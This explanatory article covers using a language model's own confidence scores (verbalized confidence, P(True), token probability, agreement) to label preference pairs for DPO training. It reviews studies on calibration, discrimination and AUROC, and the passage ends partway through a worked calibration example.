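# Ranking generated answers by a model's own confidence to make preference data

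## What is preference data, and why label it with confidence?

Preference data are comparisons between a language model's answers. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two answers to it, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Late in a model's development, once it can follow instructions, developers train it on large collections of these pairs to make answers like the preferred ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

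Usually people decide which answer gets which mark, or a program does so by checking the answers against a known solution. A cheaper method uses the model's own confidence instead of outside judgement, marking the answer with the higher confidence score as preferred. Researchers have trained models on such labels since at least 2023. How well this works depends largely on whether the scores correctly rank answers to the same question.

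The preferred answer in a pair is often only better than the other one, not correct in any absolute sense, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training. A pair can still be useful when both answers are wrong. Lambert also says the basic reason for collecting comparisons is that people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

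### How developers make a pair

The recipe for preference data is to sample several answers to one prompt, score them, and mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used a version of this recipe for a family of open Japanese models, sampling four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored most answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, with a separate safety scale for safety prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

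For helpfulness, Liu and colleagues then kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to favor longer answers. That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

Another option is to keep every pair. Four answers make six pairs and ten make 45, minus any ties. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built their data this way in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Keeping every pair yields more pairs from each batch of answers, but it also includes pairs whose scores barely differ, where a small scoring error can reverse the label.

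### From comparisons to training

A comparison gives an order, and training needs a number to optimize. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of one answer beating the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

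Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, and ≻ means "beats". The function *r*(*x*, *y*) is the hidden score, or reward, of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it, so comparisons carry no information about whether a question was easy or hard.

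The older way of using the pairs is to fit a separate reward model to them and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route. The reinforcement-learning step normally maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. That problem has an exact solution, and rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the trained model's own probabilities:

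$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is a normalizing sum over all possible answers, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is the DPO loss. Training minimizes its average over all the preference pairs, and for a single pair it is:

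$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- *h*(*y*) measures how far training has moved answer *y* from the reference model: it is 0 if the probability is unchanged, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen.
- *y*_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and *y*_l the rejected one (the loser).
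- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. Liu and colleagues used 0.5.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so *h* is 0 for every answer and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. If β is 0.5, the expression inside σ becomes 0.69, σ becomes two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

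Each update raises the probability of *y*_w and lowers that of *y*_l. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update depends on how badly the model in training currently orders the pair, measured by its change from the reference, and not on how clear the original comparison was. A pair with confidence scores of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.05, unless the developer filters or reweights the data. If the label is reversed, the update raises the probability of the worse answer.

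### Where the order comes from

Human raters can compare almost anything, including qualities with no answer key, such as tone and usefulness. According to the slides of *Lecture 8*, which accompany Lambert's book, the single number recorded for each choice combines helpfulness, honesty, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and whatever the framing of the comparison suggested.

Estimates of the price of a human-labelled pair vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour at $1.30 to $1.55, based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, with 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work on each. Hard material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain comparison of two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took about 419 seconds.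 At that pace, labelling the 154,561 pairs behind the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would have taken roughly 18,000 hours. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks.

A judge model, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, can replace the rater. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled pairs this way for between one and two cents each. Their judge voted 32 times on every pair, and on average about 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched the majority. They warn that this agreement shows that the verdicts are stable, not that they match what people prefer.

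**Verified labels** come from checking an answer against something outside the model, such as a known solution, a test that code must pass, or a reference text. In mathematics, the preferred answer can be a correct one and the rejected answer an incorrect one. Most of the work is in getting the solution, because checking an answer against it takes almost none. Long factual writing is harder to check because a biography makes dozens of claims. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each generated biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. Automatic checking against Wikipedia removes most of that cost, but it needs a good article on the subject and a reliable program to decide whether the article supports each claim.

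**Confidence labels** need only the model and some computing time. A common one is the agreement score, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Tian and colleagues turned each claim in a passage into a question, sampled 20 answers to it, and used the share of answers in the largest matching group as the score. They still used a second model to extract the claims and write the questions, but they didn't need a person to read the passage or a program to look anything up.

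### One question, four answers

An invented example shows how much the orders can differ. The prompt is "Where was the cellist Yo-Yo Ma born?" and the correct answer is Paris. A developer samples four answers to rank, then 20 more to measure agreement. New York is the answer in 11 of those 20, Paris in 6, Shanghai in 2 and Boston in 1. A hurried rater who looks nothing up ranks the four answers by how informative and plausible they seem.

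| Answer | Rater's rank | Verified label | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Paris." | 3 | correct | 0.30 |
| B. "In Paris, to Chinese parents; he moved to New York as a child." | 1 | correct | 0.30 |
| C. "In New York City, into a family of musicians." | 2 | wrong | 0.55 |
| D. "Shanghai." | 4 | wrong | 0.10 |

Four answers make six pairs. A and B are both right about the birthplace and C and D are both wrong, so the better answer is known from the verified labels in only four pairs. The rater gets one of those four wrong by placing C above A. Ranking by agreement gets two wrong by placing C above both A and B. The label flip rate is the share of pairs in which the worse answer is marked as preferred, so it is 25% for this rater and 50% for agreement.

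If a developer keeps only the top and bottom answers, the rater's ranking gives the pair B over D, which is sound. Ranking by agreement gives C over D, which compares two wrong birthplaces. Training on that pair makes the model more likely to answer New York, but doesn't teach it whether to prefer New York or Paris.

If the counts were swapped, so that 11 of the 20 samples named Paris and 6 named New York, labeling by agreement would get all four decidable pairs right. It would do better than the rater and cost almost nothing.

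### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

In this literature, confidence is a number that represents how likely an answer is to be correct. It may come from the model's token probabilities, repeated samples, or the model's own written estimate.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

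Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. If a model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its scores can't be used to rank answers. A model that gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98% is badly overconfident, but its scores still rank all the right answers above the wrong ones.

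To build preference pairs, confidence scores must separate right from wrong answers to the same question, and good results across a whole test do not guarantee that. Scores may be high on easy questions and low on hard ones, which separates right from wrong answers overall but does not help choose between two answers to the same hard question. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 198 graduate-level science questions. When all the answers were pooled, correct ones had a large probability margin over the alternatives about six percentage points more often than incorrect ones did. Among answers to the same question, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. This result from one model on one hard test shows that confidence can separate right from wrong answers across a test without doing so within single questions, but not how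 often this happens.

### Why people tried it, and the worry

Cost was one attraction of labeling by confidence, and evidence that a model's confidence is related to its correctness was another. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were in the right format. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that the answer was true, with encouraging accuracy across a range of tasks. If confidence tracks correctness, ranking answers by confidence should approximate ranking them by truth. Tian and colleagues relied on that premise in their confidence-based version of factuality tuning, which trains a model to make fewer false claims.

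A model could improve by learning from its own scores, even though they contain no new facts. Tian and colleagues explain why, using the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replied "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but ordinary pre-training, which rewards predicting whatever text comes next, would penalize it heavily for every other wording in the data. A model scores better if it spreads probability over many phrasings and many places, even Antarctica. It may therefore sometimes name a place to which it gives little probability, although its most frequent answer is correct. Training it to prefer high-confidence answers shifts probability back to the answer it already gives most often.

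Ranking by confidence helps only where the model's favoured answer is right. If that answer is wrong, an agreement score ranks it above any correct answer among the samples, so the method cannot correct errors the model makes confidently.

Such errors are not rare. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family on hard science and mathematics questions. In every setting, agreement predicted whether the majority answer was correct, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). On the science questions, when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding suggests that samples may agree on a wrong answer because they share a memorized shortcut, a misconception, or a habit of picking an option by its position. The models date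 from April 2025 and the questions were hard, so the 48% figure may not hold for newer models or easier material.

Models can also give false answers when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers about facts that the models demonstrably had, and between 9% and 43% of those answers had high certainty, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Correct answers still had higher certainty overall.

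Reasoning before answering reduces the problem but does not remove it either. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness. But the set of problems where choosing among different answers could matter also shrank by a factor of 2.7.

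Training can then entrench the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in a method that rewards whichever answer wins a majority vote. When the most popular answer is wrong, training rewards the samples that repeat it and gives nothing to the correct ones, so the wrong answer takes a larger share of the next vote and the correct answer appears less and less often. DPO on a fixed set of pairs goes through this loop only once. A developer who samples and labels again after each round of training repeats it, and in the invented case above, New York would probably start the second round with more than its 11 votes in 20.

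## How is a confidence score obtained, and what does it measure?

The agreement score in the Yo-Yo Ma example, which counts repeated answers, is one of four common measures of a model's confidence. A developer can also ask the model how sure it is, ask it whether an answer is true, or look up the probability it gave to the words of the answer. These measures can rank the same answers differently, so the choice of measure can affect which answer becomes the preferred one in a preference pair.

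### Verbalized confidence

The most direct way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested many of the prompts that later studies adapted. The basic prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. In a two-stage version, the model answers first and the developer asks for the probability in a second message. The developer can also request several guesses with a probability for each, which ranks a set of answers to one question in a single call.

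The model can express its confidence by picking a phrase, such as "Likely" or "Almost certain", instead of giving a number. The developer then converts the phrase to a probability. Tian and colleagues based these probabilities on either a survey of 123 people or how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

Verbalized confidence works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that don't expose their internal probabilities. Writing a number alongside the answer adds a few tokens. If the answers already exist, the developer has to show them to the model and ask it to rate each one.

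### P(True)

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced P(True). The developer shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks "Is the proposed answer: (A) True or (B) False?", and records how much probability the model puts on "True" as its reply:

$$P(\text{True}) = p_\theta(\text{True} \mid x, y, q)$$

Here *x* is the original prompt, *y* is the proposed answer and *q* is the true-or-false question. The method can score any candidate answer, including one the model did not write.

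P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Tian and colleagues avoided this requirement by asking the same true-or-false question repeatedly and using the share of "True" replies as an estimate. This takes several short calls per candidate instead of one.

### Answer-token probability

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has a probability given everything before it. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer:

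$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model produces these numbers as it generates an answer, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation if the service provides them. They are easiest to interpret in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single digit or letter chosen from a few options.

Free text is harder to score because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers score lower than short ones. "In Paris, to Chinese parents; he moved to New York as a child" would have a far lower probability than "Paris", although both name the same birthplace. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, also point out that token probabilities depend on grammar and word choice, and question whether they can capture uncertainty about meaning. Self-certainty,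 the measure behind a training method discussed later, averages over the tokens and uses the whole next-token distribution instead of only the probability of the token the model chose.

Raw probabilities are often too extreme, and developers commonly correct them with temperature scaling. For a question with labelled options, the corrected confidence in the chosen option ŷ is:

$$c = \frac{e^{\ell_{\hat{y}}/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

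Here ℓ_j is the log-probability of option *j*. The developer fits the temperature *T* on a separate set of questions with known answers. *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and larger values bring them closer together. With two options and *T* = 5, a raw confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.71.

### Agreement score

With *K* samples of the same prompt, the agreement score of an answer *y* is:

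$$s(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,y_k \text{ matches } y\,]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Like verbalized confidence, this method needs only the generated text. It requires generating *K* full answers for each question, although the same batch can be used to score every candidate.

A program can match names and numbers after removing differences in spelling and punctuation, but answers in sentences usually need a second model to judge whether they mean the same thing. The score is also coarse, because three samples allow only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). Two candidates that give the same answer in different words always tie, as the two Paris answers did in the earlier example.

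### Access, cost and self-report

Only verbalized confidence is a self-report in the strict sense, because the model states how sure it is. For P(True), the model judges whether an answer is true, and the developer infers the confidence from the probability of that verdict. The other two measures describe how the model behaves when it answers and involve no question about confidence.

| Measure | Self-report? | Access needed | Extra cost |
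|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Yes | Text | A few tokens, or one short call per answer |
| P(True) | Partly | Token probabilities, or repeated calls | One or more short calls per answer |
| Answer-token probability | No | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement score | No | Text | Several full answers per question |

Researchers usually evaluate these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The three studies that follow score one answer per question, so they measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers across a test, not among several answers to the same question.

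### Commitment and correctness

If a model rates one answer at 90% and another at 60%, the natural reading is that the first is more likely to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested a different reading, in which the number mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand behind its answer. The design comes from animal experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts a new trial. For language models it had these steps:

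1. The model answered a multiple-choice question with a single digit and no reasoning. Kumaran recorded the answer-token probability and corrected it with a temperature fitted on separate questions.
2. In a new call, the model saw the question and its answer and rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another call asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Neither call mentioned that the model could later withhold the answer.
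3. In a final call, the model saw the question and answer again and chose either to give the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain.

Kumaran then measured how well each score predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model later abstained. The first four models ran without reasoning. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options, and science and technical questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options. Each test had 500 questions, except that the two Gemma models and GPT-4o answered 2,000 from SimpleQA.

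The table gives each score's AUROC for correctness and the gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness. A positive gap means the score was better at predicting the model's later abstention than the correctness of its answer. "Rating" is the ten-step scale and "token" is the corrected answer-token probability.

| Test and model | Rating: correctness | Token: correctness | Rating: gap | Token: gap |
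|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.623 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.660 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.742 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.734 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.597 | 0.671 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.637 | 0.800 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.615 | 0.728 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
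| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 0.645 | 0.714 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than the ratings did in all eight rows. The ratings separated them better than chance, but only weakly. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's ratings predicted its later decision with an AUROC of about 0.80 but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that "It's better to be safe than sorry". Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the ratings still predicted abstention decisions better than they predicted correctness in nearly every case.

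A gap like this could arise even if the ratings reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, its confidence will predict abstention perfectly but correctness less well, because some answers above 0.6 are wrong and some below it are right.

Kumaran tried to rule this out with a residual analysis. For each model and test, the analysis used a straight-line fit to predict the rating from token probability, then subtracted the prediction to leave the part of the rating that token probability could not explain. This leftover part predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is about chance. In several cases, a higher leftover rating went with slightly more wrong answers. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that the rating could not explain still predicted both correctness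 (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

The abstention half of that result is less decisive than Kumaran suggests. If a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, random noise in its confidence also moves some answers across that threshold, so the leftover part could predict abstention even if it were only noise. The rating and the decision also came from very similar prompts, both of which showed the model its previous answer, and that may be enough to make them correlate. The correctness half does not depend on either point and matters more for ranking. On these tests, the ratings added almost no information about which answers were right once token probability was available.

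Kumaran also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of the two Gemma models. Immediately after Gemma 4's answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Adding a low-confidence pattern to Gemma 4's activations, after removing what the pattern shared with token probability, made the model abstain more often. This is evidence, though from only one model, that the internal state associated with stated confidence causally affects the decision to commit.

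Kumaran also tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode) on four benchmarks, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Ratings still predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 0.16. But token probability no longer had an advantage in predicting correctness, and ratings did better in four of the seven cases where both were available. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, ratings scored 0.70 and token probability scored 0.54.

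This is probably because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final token, so that token gets a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this on some benchmarks by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the model's answer at that point. Even so, the probability of a single token seems to reflect little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

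If stated confidence partly measures commitment, preference pairs built from it will partly reward answers that the model was already willing to give. Some of those answers will also be correct, because every model in the study abstained more often after errors. But on hard multiple-choice questions without reasoning, stated confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were correct.

### A better result on trivia

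A smaller study three months later reached a much more favorable result. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 short factual questions from TriviaQA to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model wrote its answer and confidence together. The researchers then asked for P(True) in a second call and sampled three more answers to measure agreement. They had no access to token probabilities, so their P(True) is a number written by the model, in effect a two-stage verbalized confidence.

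| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence written with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), written in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of the first and third | 0.973 | 0.926 |

These AUROCs measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones on the 99 questions that remained after the researchers dropped one with a disputed answer. Stated confidence did very well, and agreement did clearly worse. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. An agreement score gives those wrong answers the highest possible value, the same as right answers that all the samples agreed on.

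The study's main weakness is how few errors the models made. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. A tenth error, given more confidence than any right answer, would have lowered that AUROC from 0.956 to 0.86. This is why Meyer and colleagues call their intervals descriptive. The small differences in the table, such as the one between Sonnet's two kinds of stated confidence, could easily reverse with another 100 questions.

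Checking the answer key also had a large effect. The automatic matching rule marked 14 DeepSeek answers and 12 Sonnet answers as wrong. When the researchers read them, they found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right, and that each model's list also included the disputed question. The key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, for example, when the correct number was eight. Right answers with high confidence had looked like overconfident errors. But the researchers read only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the matching rule accepted would still count as right.

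DeepSeek also wrote 100 biographical claims with a confidence score for each. Confidence averaged 0.919 for claims that the evidence supported and 0.830 for those it contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.90, so this result is weak evidence about longer writing.

### Why the results differ

Small numbers make the exact TriviaQA scores uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.95 and 0.6, especially since both models scored so high. The gap more likely comes from the questions. The TriviaQA models were right more than 90% of the time, and the occasional question a model cannot answer may be fairly easy to detect. Kumaran's non-reasoning models were right on 54% to 65% of SimpleQA questions and 29% to 49% of MMLU-Pro questions.

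The SimpleQA questions also had wrong options written to resemble the correct answer. In 76% to 84% of their errors, the models chose the most similar one. Such an option can seem familiar even when the model could not have produced the answer unaided, and a question without options gives no such cue. Stated confidence may work better when a model produces an answer than when it chooses between plausible alternatives.

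Newer models could also have contributed, since the two studies shared no models. But Gemini 3 Flash, a recent reasoning model, reached only 0.64 with its confidence ratings on SimpleQA, so newer models don't always score well. The timing of the confidence question seems less important. Kumaran asked it in a separate call, and Meyer and colleagues got good results both that way and when the model wrote its confidence alongside the answer.

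The studies also compared stated confidence with different measures. Kumaran compared it with token probability and did not measure agreement, while Meyer and colleagues compared it with agreement and had no access to token probability. Stated confidence could be worse than token probability on hard questions and better than three-sample agreement on easy ones.

### Repeated sampling in reasoning models

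Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of stated confidence with agreement in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities, most with several hundred questions. For each question they generated ten full answers, each with a stated confidence from 1 to 100, and repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to see how the scores improved with more samples.

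When several samples were drawn, the scores were based on the most common answer. The agreement score was the share of samples that gave that answer, the verbalized score was the average confidence among those samples, and a third score was the plain average of the two. The table shows AUROC for correctness, averaged over the models and tasks.

| Measure | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technical | Humanities |
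|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, stated confidence was better than agreement at the same number of samples. Eight-sample agreement beat a single stated confidence score in all three fields, but it took about eight times as much computation. This matters for reasoning models because every sample includes a full chain of reasoning, which Del and colleagues allowed to run to 60,000 tokens.

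There were some exceptions to these averages. On law questions, a single stated confidence reached only 0.574, and agreement did better at every number of samples. Agreement also did better on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, although there were only 60 of these and the estimates varied widely.

Combining the two measures helped far more than taking more samples of either one. Two samples scored on both confidence and agreement did better than eight scored on only one. The balance between the measures hardly mattered as long as each had some weight. With two samples, agreement can take only two values (the answers match or they don't), so part of the gain probably comes from using stated confidence to break ties. The measures were only weakly correlated at first and became more alike as samples were added, which fits the finding that most of the gain came early.

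Meyer and colleagues did not find the same benefit. Averaging stated confidence with agreement raised DeepSeek's AUROC slightly and lowered Sonnet's, but neither change could be distinguished from noise. Stated confidence alone already had an AUROC above 0.93 for both models, which left little room for improvement, and the sample was far too small to detect a modest improvement. The result from 17 tasks is the better guide, at least for open reasoning models of this size.

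Del and colleagues scored only the most common answer to each question, which limits how useful their results are for making preference pairs. The same calculation could give each competing answer its own agreement and average confidence, but they did not test whether that would rank the answers correctly.

### The effect of wording

A model's stated confidence depends on how the developer asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the request. One new prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The new scores differed from the original P(True) by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a developer using that cutoff would have kept a different set of answers.

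The changes did not consistently raise or lower AUROC. A paraphrase raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two alternatives lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these differences may be noise. There is stronger evidence that the scores themselves moved, because it draws on all 99 answers.

Changing the scale had a larger effect in Kumaran's data. When the same model rated the same answers in words and in numbers, the rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.36 to 0.51 on SimpleQA and as low as 0.03 on MMLU-Pro. Of Gemma 4's 296 valid numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro, 292 were exactly 100, which made them almost useless for ranking answers. Its verbal ratings on the same test were somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.637.

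Del and colleagues compared six prompts on their reasoning models. Three asked the model to rate its confidence when it answered, and three had the model read the finished reasoning and rate its confidence in a second pass. AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 in mathematics, from 0.720 to 0.772 in science and from 0.680 to 0.718 in the humanities. A plain request for confidence in the final answer was among the best prompts in mathematics and science. The second-pass prompt that told the model to look for hedging and hesitation had the lowest AUROC in all three fields, even though the model read the same reasoning with all three second-pass prompts.

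Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts, 11 models and 10 datasets, and similarly concluded that how well a stated confidence can be trusted depends strongly on the prompt. They suggest that this is why earlier studies disagreed about whether such scores were well calibrated.

Rewording the prompt can change confidence scores without changing the ranking. If a new prompt lowers the score of every answer to a question by 0.05, their order stays the same. But if it lowers one answer from 0.90 to 0.84 and leaves another at 0.87, the preferred and rejected answers swap. Scoring all the candidates with the same prompt prevents shared shifts from affecting the ranking, but when two scores are close, their order can still depend on how that prompt is worded.

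## Must confidence be calibrated to order answers correctly?

Confidence can order answers correctly without being calibrated. Miscalibration changes the order only when it affects the competing answers differently, for example because one is longer.

### The two formulas

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use the standard formula:

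$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 42 of them right (70%), then gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.5 and gets 20 right (50%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Because the formula takes absolute values, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy.

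AUROC measures discrimination. If *s*⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and *s*⁻ the score of a randomly chosen wrong one, then:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A tie gets half credit, which is the average result of breaking ties at random. The 100 answers above form 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 840 pairs and ties in 1,156, so the AUROC is about 0.60.

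### Why uniform overconfidence is harmless

AUROC and the preference labels depend only on which of two scores is larger, so applying a strictly increasing function *g* to every score changes neither. For example, *g*(*s*) = 0.9 + 0.1*s* turns 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 into 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. The new scores may be wildly overconfident, but they rank the answers in the same order. DPO receives only the labels, so it would train on identical data.

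The rescaling can differ from question to question. A model might inflate all its scores on law questions and deflate all those on history questions. The answers to each question would keep their order, but the model's AUROC over the whole test could fall, because a wrong answer about law might outscore a right one about history.

In practice, too, one confidence measure can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight confidence measures on multiple-choice questions about medical images, using 12 models that accept both images and text. The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best measures for discrimination on 11 of the 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several. For Molmo-72B, it had an AUROC of 0.598 and an ECE of 0.346. The average probability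 of all the answer's tokens had a much better ECE of 0.119, but its AUROC was 0.513, barely above chance. A developer who chose between these two measures by ECE would pick the worse one for ranking.

### Perfect calibration without a ranking

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. The model gets each easy question right in 95% of its samples and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. It gets each hard question right in 20% of its samples and gives every answer a confidence of 0.20. With 100 answers of each kind, the counts are:

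| Questions | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 95 | 5 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 20 | 80 |

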